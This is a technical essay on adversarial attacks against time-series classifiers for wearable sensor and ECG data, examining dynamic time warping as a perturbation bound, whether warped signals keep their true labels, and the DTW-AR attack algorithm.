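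$$\sin(\theta + \varphi) - \sin\theta = 2\sin(\varphi/2)\,\cos(\theta + \varphi/2).$$

The largest change at any reading is $2\sin(\varphi/2) = 0.74$. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a root-mean-square change of 0.52, so the $\ell_2$ norm of the change over the window is about $0.52 \times \sqrt{128} \approx 5.9$.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues capped noise at 0.1 per reading. Over 128 readings, that cap limits the noise's $\ell_2$ norm to $0.1 \times \sqrt{128} = 1.13$. Under the same cap, this sine can shift by at most 8 milliseconds, less than half the interval between two readings.

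When a signal is stretched, the error grows along the window. Under a 5% stretch, $X'(t) = X(0.95t)$, so if $t$ counts from 0, each reading comes from $0.05t$ steps earlier. The first eight readings stay within the 0.1 cap. Halfway through the window, the displacement is 3.2 steps and the change can reach 0.78. At the last reading, the stretched and original values differ by 1.37. In a longer window, the stretched sine would lag by half a cycle after 250 readings and could then take the opposite value to the original.

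| Change to the sine | Largest change at one reading | $\ell_2$ norm over 128 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with a cap of 0.1 | 0.10 | at most 1.13 |
| Shift of 1 reading (20 ms) | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Shift of 3 readings (60 ms) | 0.74 | 5.9 |
| Shift of 5 readings (100 ms) | 1.18 | 9.4 |
| 5% stretch | 1.37 | 6.9 |
| Replacement by a flat line at 0 | 1.00 | 7.9 |

### From displacement to noise

The same reasoning works for any signal. Let $S$ be the largest difference between two neighbouring readings of a channel, including any readings from outside the window that the distortion brings in. With linear interpolation, the signal never changes faster than $S$ per step, so

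$$|X(\tau(t)) - X(t)| \le S\,|\tau(t) - t|.$$

Squaring the bound for each reading and summing over the window gives $\|X' - X\|_2 \le S\,\|u\|_2$, where $u(t) = \tau(t) - t$ is the displacement. For the sine, $S$ is about 0.25, so the bound on the change in any one reading is 0.75 for a 3-reading shift, just above the true maximum of 0.74. The bound is loose for long shifts of a repetitive signal. A shift of 25 readings is one full cycle and leaves the sine unchanged, but the bound allows each reading to change by 6.3.

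The inequality also implies that a cap of $\varepsilon$ per reading is certain to cover every displacement of up to $\varepsilon / S$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 0.4 steps for the sine, but ten steps, or 0.2 seconds, for a sensor at rest whose neighbouring readings differ by at most 0.01. The same $\varepsilon$ is therefore only certain to cover smaller timing changes when movement is sharper.

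### Dynamic time warping

To find the best match between the time steps of two windows $X$ and $Z$, each $T$ steps long, dynamic time warping (DTW) starts from a cost matrix, a grid in which cell $(i, j)$ holds the mismatch between step $i$ of $X$ and step $j$ of $Z$:

$$c(i,j) = \sum_{c'=1}^{n} \big(X_{c'}(i) - Z_{c'}(j)\big)^2.$$

An alignment path starts at cell $(1, 1)$ and ends at cell $(T, T)$. Each move advances $i$ by one, $j$ by one, or both. A step of one series can therefore match several steps of the other, but the path never goes back in time and never skips a step. DTW is the cheapest total over all paths:

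$$\mathrm{DTW}(X, Z) = \min_P \sum_{(i,j) \in P} c(i,j).$$

Two series of five readings already have 321 possible paths, and, as Martinez Lopez notes, the number grows exponentially with length. Programs avoid trying them all by computing $D(i,j)$, the cost of the cheapest path from the start to each cell:

$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

The first cell is $D(1,1) = c(1,1)$, cells outside the grid are treated as infinite, and the last cell, $D(T,T)$, is the result. Computation time grows with the square of $T$. A window of 128 readings requires computing 16,384 cells, while the Euclidean distance requires 128 comparisons.

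Take $X = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$ and $Z = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$, which contain the same peak one step apart. They differ by 1 at the second and third readings, so their squared Euclidean distance is 2. The recursion fills the grid with these values of $D$:

| | $Z_1 = 0$ | $Z_2 = 1$ | $Z_3 = 0$ | $Z_4 = 0$ | $Z_5 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2 = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
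| $X_3 = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $X_4 = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_5 = 0$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom-right cell is 0, so the DTW distance is 0. One path with this cost is $(1,1), (2,1), (3,2), (4,3), (5,4), (5,5)$. It matches both leading zeros of $X$ to the single leading zero of $Z$, the peak of $X$ to the peak of $Z$, and the last zero of $X$ to the last two zeros of $Z$.

Jain (2019) proves in *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* that the DTW distance between two series is zero exactly when they become identical after merging runs of repeated readings. Both series here reduce to $(0, 1, 0)$. The series $(0, 1, 1, 1, 0)$ does too, so its DTW distance to either is also zero, even though its peak lasts three times as long.

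Repeated values affect DTW when the values being matched differ. In Jain's example, the total squared difference between $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$ is 1, but between $(0, 1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$ it is 2, because the 2 has to match both ones. Taking square roots does not make DTW a true distance, because the results still violate the triangle inequality. The series $(0, 1, 1)$ is 0 from $(0, 1)$, and $(0, 1)$ is 1 from $(0, 2)$, yet $(0, 1, 1)$ is $\sqrt{2}$ from $(0, 2)$.

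### What DTW does not forgive

DTW changes which readings are compared but not their values, so a change of amplitude increases the distance. If the peak in $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$ doubles to 2, the closest value in the original signal is 1, so DTW is 1, the same as the squared Euclidean distance.

In *Searching and Mining Trillions of Time Series Subsequences under Dynamic Time Warping*, Rakthanmanon, Campana and colleagues (2012) tested a nearest-neighbour DTW classifier on recordings of hand movements. Its error rate rose from 8.7% on normalised series to 19.3% after random amplitude changes of up to 10%, and to 32.6% after random offsets of up to 10%. The usual remedy is to subtract each window's mean and divide by its standard deviation. For a wearable, that also removes information about the direction of gravity, which is often the main difference between standing and lying down.

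DTW's fixed endpoints cause a second problem, because the last readings of the two signals must be aligned with each other. Re-cutting $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$ one step later, from a recording whose next reading is 1, gives $(0, 1, 0, 0, 1)$. The peak in the middle still aligns without adding any distance, but the new 1 at the end must be aligned with the old 0, so the DTW distance is 1.

For the sine with a 60-millisecond shift, the DTW distance is about 1.09, while the squared Euclidean distance is 34.9. The whole 1.09 comes from the first three readings of the original and the last three of the shifted version, which have no counterparts. The DTW distance is larger for the 5% stretch because its last reading is $-0.89$ and the original's is 0.48, so the final pair alone adds 1.88.

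In *Prefix and Suffix Invariant Dynamic Time Warping*, Silva, Batista and Keogh (2016) compared two sign-language recordings and found that the first 6% of their length accounted for 70.5% of the distance. They expect a similar problem when software cuts walking signals into gait cycles. Their modified version of DTW lets the path start and finish up to $r$ readings away from the corners. With $r = 3$, the shifted sine would have a distance of zero.

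### The containment theorem

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, propose DTW as the distance for adversarial examples. Their theoretical case rests on a theorem stating that, at the same bound $\delta$, the DTW neighbourhood of any window strictly contains the Euclidean one:

$$\{X' : \mathrm{DTW}(X, X') \le \delta\} \supset \{X' : \|X - X'\|_2^2 \le \delta\}.$$

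The containment holds because DTW is the minimum cost over all paths, including the diagonal path $(1,1), (2,2), \ldots, (T,T)$. The diagonal path matches every reading to the one at the same step, so its cost is $\|X - X'\|_2^2$, and DTW cannot be larger.

*Exact Indexing of Time Series under Dynamic Time Warping* (2020) applies much the same reasoning to the Sakoe-Chiba band, a common limit on how far a path may stray from the diagonal. It points out that a wider band allows every path that a narrower one does. The neighbourhoods therefore grow with the band, starting from the Euclidean one at width zero.

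Noise under a cap of 0.1 has a squared $\ell_2$ norm of at most 1.28. With $\delta = 1.28$, the DTW neighbourhood includes the sine shifted by 60 milliseconds, even though its squared Euclidean distance from the original is 27 times that limit. The neighbourhood still excludes the sine stretched by 5%, because of the mismatch in that final pair of samples.

The containment theorem depends on squaring the mismatches, although Belkhouja and colleagues allow other local costs and report that the choice doesn't affect performance. Suppose every reading of $X$ is 0, $X'$ is the same except for one reading of 0.5, and $\delta = 0.3$. The squared Euclidean distance is 0.25, which is within the bound, but DTW with absolute differences is 0.5, which is outside it.

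### Where the theorem fails

The word "strictly" is wrong for some windows. If every reading of $X$ equals $k$, then matching $X'(j)$ to any step of $X$ costs $(X'(j) - k)^2$. Every path must match each reading of $X'$ at least once, and the diagonal matches each exactly once, so DTW equals the squared Euclidean distance and the two neighbourhoods are identical at every $\delta$. The diagonal is therefore always optimal for a constant series, and the published proof is wrong to dismiss that possibility as absurd.

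A similar exception applies to moving signals when $\delta$ is very small. Any path that leaves the diagonal must match one reading of $X'$ to two neighbouring readings of $X$. If neighbouring readings always differ by at least $g$, the squared differences along such a path sum to at least $g^2/2$. When $\delta$ is below $g^2/2$, only the diagonal path can stay within it, so the neighbourhoods coincide again. For the sampled sine, this threshold is about 0.0001, which is too small to matter in practice.

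The constant series matters more, because a person sitting still produces something close to one. If all readings of $X$ lie within a range $R$, replacing each with any other changes the window by at most $R\sqrt{T}$ in $\ell_2$. Every $X'$ in the DTW neighbourhood therefore satisfies

$$\|X - X'\|_2 \le \sqrt{\delta} + R\sqrt{T}.$$

With $\delta = 1.28$, $R = 0.01$ and $T = 128$, the right-hand side is 1.24, compared with 1.13 for the Euclidean neighbourhood. An attack with a DTW bound is then little more than a noise attack, so its success on sitting windows is little evidence that the classifier is sensitive to timing.

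Even where the DTW neighbourhood is strictly larger, its size does not make it better, since doubling a Euclidean bound also produces a strictly larger set. The theorem shows containment but not whether the added windows keep their labels, so it does not by itself support Belkhouja and colleagues' conclusion that DTW has "an appropriate bias for the time-series domain".

The same $\delta$ also allows different amounts of change under DTW and Euclidean distance. For a window of 128 readings, DTW adds up between 128 and 255 mismatches along the path that makes the total smallest. Its scale also depends on the version used. Martinez Lopez describes versions that take a square root at the end and versions that count a diagonal move twice. At the same $\delta$, the DTW attacker can make every change the Euclidean attacker can and can also warp the signal, so its success rate should be higher.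 A fairer test would set each budget separately, for instance so that people still recognise the activity equally often after either attack.

### Raising the norm bound instead

A tester would have to raise the Euclidean ($\ell_2$) bound from 1.13 to 5.9 to include the 60-millisecond shift of the sine. The higher bound would also allow shrinking the movement to about a quarter of its amplitude, adding a 10 Hz tremor nearly three quarters as strong as the movement, or inserting a single spike almost six times the movement's amplitude.

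A slightly longer shift of 100 milliseconds makes the problem worse. It changes the sine by 9.4 in $\ell_2$, while replacing the sine with a flat line changes it by only 7.9. Any $\ell_2$ bound wide enough to allow that shift therefore also lets an attacker remove the movement. An $\ell_\infty$ bound has the same flaw, since the shift changes the signal by up to 1.18 and the flat line changes it by at most 1.

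In WISDM, an activity recognition dataset, Belkhouja and colleagues found pairs of windows from different classes within an $\ell_2$ distance of 2 of each other. FGSM and PGD needed an $\varepsilon$ of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the windows, so a bound large enough for these attacks can also allow one real window to be changed into another of a different class. If that $\varepsilon$ caps each reading, as is usual for these two attacks, the noise could be far larger than 2 in $\ell_2$, and the bound could allow even more such changes.

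*Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning*, a set of slides on the same research, lists the smallest normalised distance between each pair of the six WISDM classes. These distances range from 0.003 to 0.015. Each comes from only the two closest examples, which could reflect a labelling error or a moment of transition, so the figures do not show how common such close examples are.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the dilemma in general terms. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that alters an input's true class, and suppose that some larger change leaves the class intact. Any bound large enough to include the harmless change exceeds $\varepsilon^*$, so it also includes the change that alters the class. A classifier trained to keep its label everywhere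 within that bound learns to ignore differences that change the true class.

Researchers tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a proven guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its prediction. They then made changes within that limit that led people to read a different digit. The model's predictions matched people's readings on 60% of the images changed by an automated method and 12% of those changed by hand.

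This dilemma also applies to DTW. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer than inputs of other classes is as hard as solving the classification task. The containment theorem shows that the WISDM problem also occurs under DTW. Two windows within an $\ell_2$ distance of 2 have a squared distance of at most 4, so their DTW distance is also at most 4.

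## When a distorted signal keeps its true label

No distance guarantees that an altered window still belongs to its original class, but some distances may do better than others. Belkhouja and colleagues argue that DTW does better than the $\ell_2$ norm. Their argument has three premises:

1. Windows of the same class lie closer together under DTW than under Euclidean distance.
2. Noise strong enough to fool a classifier reliably is also strong enough to carry a window into another class.
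3. Adversarial training then suffers, because the altered window still carries its old label.

### Clustering under DTW

The evidence for the first premise is a set of scatter plots made by multidimensional scaling. This method places each series on a plane so that the distances between points match the distances between series as closely as possible. In the UCR dataset SC, the classes form tighter groups under DTW than under Euclidean distance.

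A plot of this kind is only a rough guide because it compresses many dimensions into two. A group that looks separate may include a few series that lie closer to another class. A nearest-neighbour classifier tests each series individually, and it would make no errors under the ideal distance, which Tramèr and colleagues proved is hard to build.

*The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018) reports this test for three datasets of body movement. According to *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026), BasicMotions contains resting, walking, running and badminton, Epilepsy contains daily tasks and mimicked seizures, and RacketSports contains arm movements. The table gives accuracy in percent.

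| Dataset | Test windows | Euclidean | DTW, separate warp per channel | DTW, common warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 40 | 67.5 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Epilepsy | 138 | 66.7 | 97.8 | 96.4 |
| RacketSports | 152 | 86.8 | 84.2 | 80.3 |

DTW is far better on the first two datasets. On RacketSports it makes more errors than Euclidean distance, four more with separate warps and ten more with a common warp, perhaps because timing helps distinguish strokes. Across a wider range of series, *An Experimental Evaluation of Nearest Neighbour Time Series Classification* (2014) found Euclidean distance significantly less accurate than DTW and advised against using it as a benchmark.

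Belkhouja and colleagues report only 56% for a nearest-neighbour DTW classifier on Epilepsy. They limited how far the alignment path could move from the diagonal, but this probably doesn't explain the low score, because the tightest limit reduces DTW to Euclidean distance, which scored 66.7% in the archive's test.

The first premise therefore holds for many datasets, but not all. It also concerns only recorded windows, whereas an attack creates new ones. And a nearest-neighbour classifier only has to rank distances, while an attack needs a fixed bound within which every window keeps its label.

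### Noise that crosses into another class

The second premise rests on the WISDM comparison. PGD and FGSM need an $\varepsilon$ of 2 to make the classifier misclassify most windows, and some windows of different classes are within that distance of each other. But these windows may be few, and they may be the ones that the classifier already misclassifies under a weaker attack.

Noise need not change an input's true class, even when a bound allows noise large enough to do so. Tramèr and colleagues show that an $\ell_2$ change of 19 can replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch recognizable. Even their deliberate attempts to make people read a different digit often failed. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, an automated search succeeded on 37% of images and manual editing on 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%.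 An attack on a classifier is not designed to change what people see, so it would probably do so less often.

The reasoning behind the third premise is sound, since a jogging window labelled "walking" teaches a classifier to mistake jogging for walking. However, Belkhouja and colleagues kept $\varepsilon$ below 1 when they trained on FGSM and PGD examples, partly to avoid changing the class, though they did not count how many examples changed class anyway. They also gave their own DTW examples the original window's label without checking it, so the same objection applies to both kinds of training.

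### A smaller bound for DTW

By the containment theorem, DTW allows every window that Euclidean distance allows at the same bound, including those whose true class has changed. DTW can therefore preserve labels better only with a smaller bound, set low enough to exclude those windows but high enough to allow harmless changes in timing.

The 2 Hz sine shows how this could work. Suppose that a shift of 60 milliseconds is harmless but that halving the amplitude changes the label, as it might in a task that grades the strength of a movement. The squared Euclidean distance is 34.9 for the shift and 15.7 for the halving, so any Euclidean bound that allows the shift also allows the halving. The DTW distance is 1.09 for the shift. For the halving it is at least 10.9, because the halved signal never rises above 0.5 and so cannot match the original peaks. A DTW bound of 5 therefore allows the shift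 and excludes the halving.

No bound on DTW distance can guarantee that a distorted signal keeps its true label when the class depends on duration, because the DTW distance between a short peak and a long one can be zero. So whether DTW suits a task depends on what its labels mean. Oh and colleagues make a similar point about clinical data, where the transformations that preserve the label are probably specific to each task and may not be known in advance.

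### Where the window starts

Timing is most clearly irrelevant to the label when a window starts at an arbitrary point. In *Data Augmentation of Wearable Sensor Data for Parkinson's Disease Monitoring*, Um and colleagues (2017) used one-minute wrist recordings from 25 patients. A clinical expert had labelled each minute as bradykinesia (reduced and slow movement) or dyskinesia (involuntary movement). They argue that where a symptom falls within the minute has no meaning. Training on smoothly warped copies of the recordings raised accuracy from 77.54% to 82.00%.

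A shifted window keeps its true label only if it still contains the labelled activity. When Um and colleagues trained on cropped recordings, accuracy fell to 73.58%. They suggest that cropping discarded two thirds of the readings and that a crop can miss the symptoms. Activity recognition has the same problem near transitions, where a walking window shifted later may contain more sitting than walking.

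### Walking, jogging and slow gait

*Walking against jogging.* People change from walking to running at 7.7 km/h on average, at a calculated rate of 70.6 strides per minute (about 141 steps per minute), according to *The role of stride frequency for walk-to-run transition in humans*. With $\tau(t) = at$, a walk at 120 steps per minute reaches that cadence at $a = 1.18$.

The altered window combines a walking pattern with a jogging cadence, but it is not a recording of jogging, because a jogger also leaves the ground between steps and lands harder. The window may belong to neither class. Tramèr and colleagues assign such inputs to a "garbage class" and exclude them from their definition of a class-changing example. Labeling the window "jogging" is not clearly an error.

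If the label is walking intensity, a much smaller distortion can change it. *Walking cadence (steps/min) and intensity in 21–40 year olds* gives rough thresholds of 100 steps per minute for moderate walking and 130 for vigorous walking. Speeding up a walk from 98 to 101 steps per minute changes the timing by only 3% but crosses the moderate threshold, so the intensity label changes even though the activity is still walking.

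The boundaries also depend on the wearer's age and how intensity is defined. *Cadence (steps/min) and relative intensity in 61 to 85-year-olds*, which measures intensity relative to each person's capacity, puts moderate walking at 105 steps per minute and vigorous walking at 115 or 120, depending on whether the user prefers to include too many people or too few. A walk at 118 steps per minute is therefore moderate for a 30-year-old but may be vigorous for a 70-year-old.

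*Slow versus normal gait.* In a clinical test of slowness, stretching the signal changes the property being measured. Um and colleagues found that time warping helped a classifier to recognise bradykinesia, but they had removed all recordings without symptoms and all those made during walking. Their classifier never had to separate slow movement from normal movement, so we can learn little from this result about how far a tester can slow down a healthy person's gait without changing its true label.

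### Heartbeat intervals

Some diagnoses from an electrocardiogram (ECG) depend directly on durations. *Automatic wide complex tachycardia differentiation using mathematically synthesized vectorcardiogram signals* defines wide complex tachycardia as a heart rate of at least 100 beats per minute with a QRS complex (the main spike of each beat) lasting at least 120 milliseconds. A trace with a 110-millisecond QRS and a rate of 150 beats per minute meets only the rate criterion. Stretching the trace by 10% lengthens the QRS to 121 milliseconds and lowers the rate to 136 beats per minute, so it then meets both criteria.

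*A Novel Data Augmentation Strategy for Robust Deep Learning Classification* allows time warps of up to 10% on ECGs, on the grounds that they simulate natural heart rate variability. This is a poor justification when the diagnosis depends on variation in rhythm, as it does for atrial fibrillation, which doctors recognize by irregular intervals between beats. A warp that changes three 800-millisecond intervals to 720, 880 and 760 milliseconds adds that kind of irregularity.

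Raghu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Data Augmentation for Electrocardiograms*, found a related asymmetry. Their method, TaskAug, learns how strongly to alter each class of training recordings by reducing the loss on unaltered validation data. For atrial fibrillation, it learned to warp healthy recordings less than those with the disorder. Raghu and colleagues explain that warping can make a healthy recording look like atrial fibrillation, whereas an irregular rhythm usually remains irregular. Using separate strengths gave better performance than using a single strength for both classes.

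With 1,000 recordings, TaskAug raised the score for detecting atrial fibrillation from 79.8 to 82.8, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Another method, which uses DTW to warp each recording towards a reference, lowered that score from 79.8 to 77.4 but raised the score for a structural heart condition from 72.6 to 73.6. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they fit the idea that warping is riskier when rhythm defines the class.

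*A Comprehensive Inference-Time Augmentation Framework in Physiological Signals* (2026) also warps signals for atrial fibrillation detection, in this case pulse recordings. It requires the warp to be smooth and to keep events in order. These conditions prevent artificial-looking waves, but a warp that meets them can still make a regular pulse irregular.

### A jump that lasts longer

While a person is in the air, an accelerometer reads close to zero. A jump with flight time $F$ reaches a height of $gF^2/8$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, so a 0.3-second flight reaches 11 centimetres and a 0.6-second flight reaches 44. At 50 Hz, the longer flight adds 15 near-zero readings to the window, and removing 15 readings of standing still can make room for them. Matching these repeated values adds almost nothing to the DTW distance.

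"Jump" may be the correct label for both windows, but their labels should differ if the task is to grade jumps by height. The longer version is also physically inconsistent, because staying in the air twice as long requires twice the take-off speed, and the push-off in the signal has not changed.

Belkhouja and colleagues noticed that extreme alignment paths, which match a few steps of one signal to many of the other, produce signals unlike the original. Their attack therefore avoids paths near the corners of the cost matrix. This removes the worst cases but probably still allows a displacement of 15 readings in a window of 128.

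### Ways to establish the label

**Physical reasoning** can rule out signals that no movement would produce. If a limb follows the path $p(t)$, then moving along the same path with timing $\tau$ gives the acceleration

$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\,p(\tau(t)) = \tau'(t)^2\,p''(\tau(t)) + \tau''(t)\,p'(\tau(t)).$$

Time-warping the sensor signal produces only $p''(\tau(t))$, which changes when the accelerations occur but not how large they are. If the movement itself were sped up by a factor of $a = 1.18$, its accelerations, excluding gravity, would be 39% stronger than in the warped signal, and its gyroscope readings would be 18% higher. For a 3% stretch, the error in acceleration is only about 6%. *Comparison of end-to-end neural network architectures and data augmentation methods* (2021), on wearable sensors for infants, acknowledges that its warped signals do not precisely match those the altered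 movements would produce. Physical reasoning cannot determine which class a possible movement belongs to, and people who speed up also change the movement itself.

The range of a feature observed within a class is direct evidence of how far that feature can be altered without changing the true label. If recordings of walking cover cadences from 90 to 130 steps per minute, a tester can keep altered windows within that range. The recordings must come from many wearers, and a pace that is normal for one group may be rare in another. A range for a single feature also does not show whether an unusual combination of features, such as a fast cadence with soft landings, still fits the class.

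Human judges have examined altered ECGs in at least two studies, but both studies altered the signal's values rather than its timing. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) added smooth noise that made a network misclassify 74% of the traces it had previously classified correctly. Two clinicians compared 250 pairs of original and altered traces and, on average, assigned both traces to the same class in 246.5 pairs. They could tell the altered trace from the original 62% of the time with smooth noise and 95% of the time with ordinary PGD. The 95% figure does not mean that PGD altered the diagnosis, because a change can be visible without changing the class.

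In *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019), three cardiologists each classified 12 original ECG traces and 36 altered versions in random order. All three gave every altered trace the same class as its original. In a separate test, 57 crowd workers judged which of two altered traces looked closer to the original, and in 81% of comparisons they chose the one made with a smoothness measure over the one made with $\ell_2$. The workers had no medical training, so this test measured only resemblance.

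These results probably do not carry over to timing attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cardiologists judged the traces by the intervals between peaks, which the noise did not change, and Han and colleagues also list these intervals among the features that people use. A temporal distortion does change them. There appears to be no published study in which people labelled ECGs or wearable recordings whose timing had been altered. Attack papers often appeal to human perception without such a test. For example, *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* supports its claim that its attack is harder to notice by reporting a reduction of about 17.4% in $\ell_2$ size.

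Accelerometer data is hard to label by eye because few people can recognise an activity from a plot of three acceleration axes. A more practical way to test whether a warped signal keeps its label is to have volunteers wear the sensor and perform the movement at the altered pace while being filmed. The new sensor recording has a known label and can be compared with the warped signal to see how they differ.

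**An independent classifier** can check thousands of windows with little effort, but adversarial examples often transfer, so a second network may make the same error as the first. It may also keep its original label after the true class has changed, as the certified digit classifier did. A program that measures cadence or beat intervals directly is a safer check because it tests the property that defines the label.

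### Setting limits for each class and task

The following rule combines these methods:

1. State what the label means, and list the timing quantities $q_1, \dots, q_m$ that help to decide it, such as cadence, flight time or the variation between beats.
2. For each class, set a lower limit $l_j$ and an upper limit $u_j$ for every quantity. Use the definition of the class if it gives a threshold, and otherwise use recordings from many people. Leave a margin near any boundary that varies between people.
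3. Allow a distorted window $X'$ only if $l_j \le q_j(X') \le u_j$ for every quantity.
4. Reject or correct signals that are physically inconsistent, and have people check a sample of the rest, or re-enact the movements.

For a uniform stretch and a rate such as cadence, the third step becomes

$$\frac{l}{q(X)} \le a \le \frac{u}{q(X)}.$$

In the study of walking and running, the transition rate had a standard deviation of 3.2 strides (6.4 steps) per minute. Two standard deviations below the mean is about 128 steps per minute, a cautious upper limit for walking. For a walk at 120 steps per minute, $a$ can therefore be at most 1.07. The table applies the rule to this walk and three other cases.

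| Task and class | Re-cutting the window | Uniform stretch | Local warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, against jogging | Allowed while the person is still walking | $a$ up to 1.07, with a lower limit from recordings of slow walking | Cadence stays within the same limits at every step |
| Moderate walking, ages 21 to 40 | Allowed while the pace is steady | $a$ from 0.83 to 1.08 | Average cadence stays between 100 and 130 |
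| Normal rhythm, against atrial fibrillation | Allowed while the rhythm is normal | Allowed within normal heart rates | No more variation between beats than in recordings of normal rhythm |
| Atrial fibrillation | Allowed while the irregular rhythm is present | Allowed within recorded heart rates | Wider than for normal rhythm, if the intervals stay irregular |
| Jumps graded by height | Allowed if the window contains the whole jump | None | None during push-off or flight |

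A 2.56-second window contains only about five steps at this pace, and one step more or less changes the cadence estimate by 23 steps per minute. The tester should therefore measure cadence from the surrounding recording or from the exact intervals between steps. If neither a definition nor recordings can set a limit, the tester should exclude that distortion from the attack, because a changed prediction might be correct.

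## DTW-AR: an attack constrained by dynamic time warping

Belkhouja and colleagues based an attack on their argument for DTW and called it DTW-AR (Dynamic Time Warping for Adversarial Robustness). Given a window $X$ and a wrong class $t$, the attack searches for a window $X'$ that the classifier labels $t$ and that is close to $X$ under DTW.

DTW-AR uses gradient descent, which can set each of the $nT$ readings to any value. It has no timing function $\tau$, so it does not apply a warp directly, and it uses DTW only to measure how close the result is to the original signal. Because small noise also counts as close under DTW, the result can be a warp, noise or a mixture of the two.

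### The misclassification loss

The first part of the loss comes from the Carlini and Wagner attack. Let $z_y$ be the network's score for class $y$ before it converts the scores into probabilities. Then

$$L_{\text{label}}(X') = \max\Big\{\max_{y \ne t} z_y(X') - z_t(X'),\ \rho\Big\}, \qquad \rho = -5.$$

If the highest-scoring other class scores 6 and the target scores 2, the loss is 4, and gradient descent raises the target's score relative to that class. The loss falls until the target leads by 5, which makes it about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. The loss then stays at $-5$ and its gradient is zero, so the remaining steps can bring the altered window closer to the original instead of increasing the lead indefinitely. Belkhouja and colleagues chose a lead of 5 so that the altered windows would also fool networks other than the one used to make them.

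### The direct version with soft-DTW

The obvious way to keep $X'$ close to $X$ is to add their DTW distance to the loss. Plain DTW is awkward for this because its gradient jumps whenever the cheapest alignment path changes. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, replaced the minimum in the DTW recursion with a soft minimum:

$$\min\nolimits^{\gamma}\{a_1, \dots, a_k\} = -\gamma \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-a_i/\gamma}.$$

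For two paths with costs 1 and 2 and $\gamma = 1$, the soft minimum is 0.69. The gradient gives the cheaper path a weight of 0.73 and the other a weight of 0.27. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the soft minimum is almost exactly 1 and the cheaper path gets nearly all the weight. For squared mismatches on one channel, the gradient for a reading of $X'$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial X'(j)} = 2\sum_i E_{ij}\big(X'(j) - X(i)\big),$$

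where $E_{ij}$ is the total weight of the paths that match step $i$ to step $j$. Each reading therefore moves towards a weighted average of the original readings that it might match.

The direct attack minimises $L_{\text{label}}$ plus the soft-DTW distance. Belkhouja and colleagues object that the computation per iteration grows with the square of the window length. For a window of 128 readings, 5,000 iterations require computing 82 million grid cells, plus a second pass over each grid for the gradient. This is manageable for a short activity window, but the objection is stronger for their Heartbeat dataset, which has 405 time steps and 61 channels. There, a single pass compares about ten million pairs of readings.

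Their other objection, that the direct attack follows only the optimal path and so finds only one adversarial example per window, is not quite right. Soft-DTW averages over all paths, and an attacker could also get different results by starting from different random points, as PGD does. Belkhouja and colleagues also describe the direct attack as a special case of DTW-AR in which the chosen path is the optimal one. That holds only as $\gamma$ approaches zero, and only if the program recomputes the optimal path at every step, whereas DTW-AR keeps the same path throughout.

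They also state that they could not compare DTW-AR with an exact-DTW attack because DTW is not differentiable. Cuturi and Blondel explain that, for continuous data, the optimal path is almost always unique, and plain DTW then has a gradient. Jumps in this gradient probably make an exact-DTW attack less effective, but they don't make it impossible.

### A random path in place of the best one

DTW-AR avoids the search for the best path by drawing one path $P$ at random and keeping it. The mismatch along that path is

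$$C_P(X, X') = \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \lVert X(i) - X'(j) \rVert.$$

For a window of 128 readings, this takes at most one sixty-fourth as many comparisons as the full grid. The second part of the loss is then

$$L_{\text{DTW}}(X') = \alpha_1\, C_P(X, X') - \alpha_2\, C_{\text{diag}}(X, X'),$$

where $C_{\text{diag}}$ is the mismatch along the diagonal path. Subtracting it rewards windows that are far from the original in the ordinary, step-by-step sense. Belkhouja and colleagues added this reward to push the attack towards examples that noise attacks miss.

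The 2 Hz sine illustrates the first term, with mismatches measured as absolute differences. Suppose the path matches each reading of $X'$ to the reading of $X$ three steps earlier, except near the ends. Along this path, the cost between the unaltered sine and itself is about 60, although the DTW distance is zero. Minimising the path cost alone turns $X'$ into a copy of the sine delayed by 60 milliseconds, leaving a cost of about 1 from the ends.

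The random path therefore determines the timing change that the attack moves towards. Gradient descent adjusts the values but does not search for a more harmful path. A grid search over shifts does the reverse, varying only the timing. A high success rate for DTW-AR is weak evidence that a classifier is sensitive to timing, because the attacker optimised only the values.

### Algorithm 1

The published procedure, with the settings for the attack experiments, is as follows:

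1. Draw a random alignment path $P$ that avoids two corners of the grid.
2. Set $X' = X$.
3. Compute $L = L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{DTW}}$, with $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0.5$ and $\rho = -5$.
4. Replace $X'$ with $X' - 0.01\,\nabla_{X'} L$.
5. Repeat the previous two steps up to 5,000 times.
6. Return the version of $X'$ from the step with the lowest $L_{\text{DTW}}$.

On examples from the AtrialFibrillation dataset, the misclassification loss reached its floor while the path cost was still falling. Belkhouja and colleagues concluded that the two losses need no further weighting. If reducing the path cost then brings the target's lead below 5, the misclassification loss becomes active again and pushes the lead back up.

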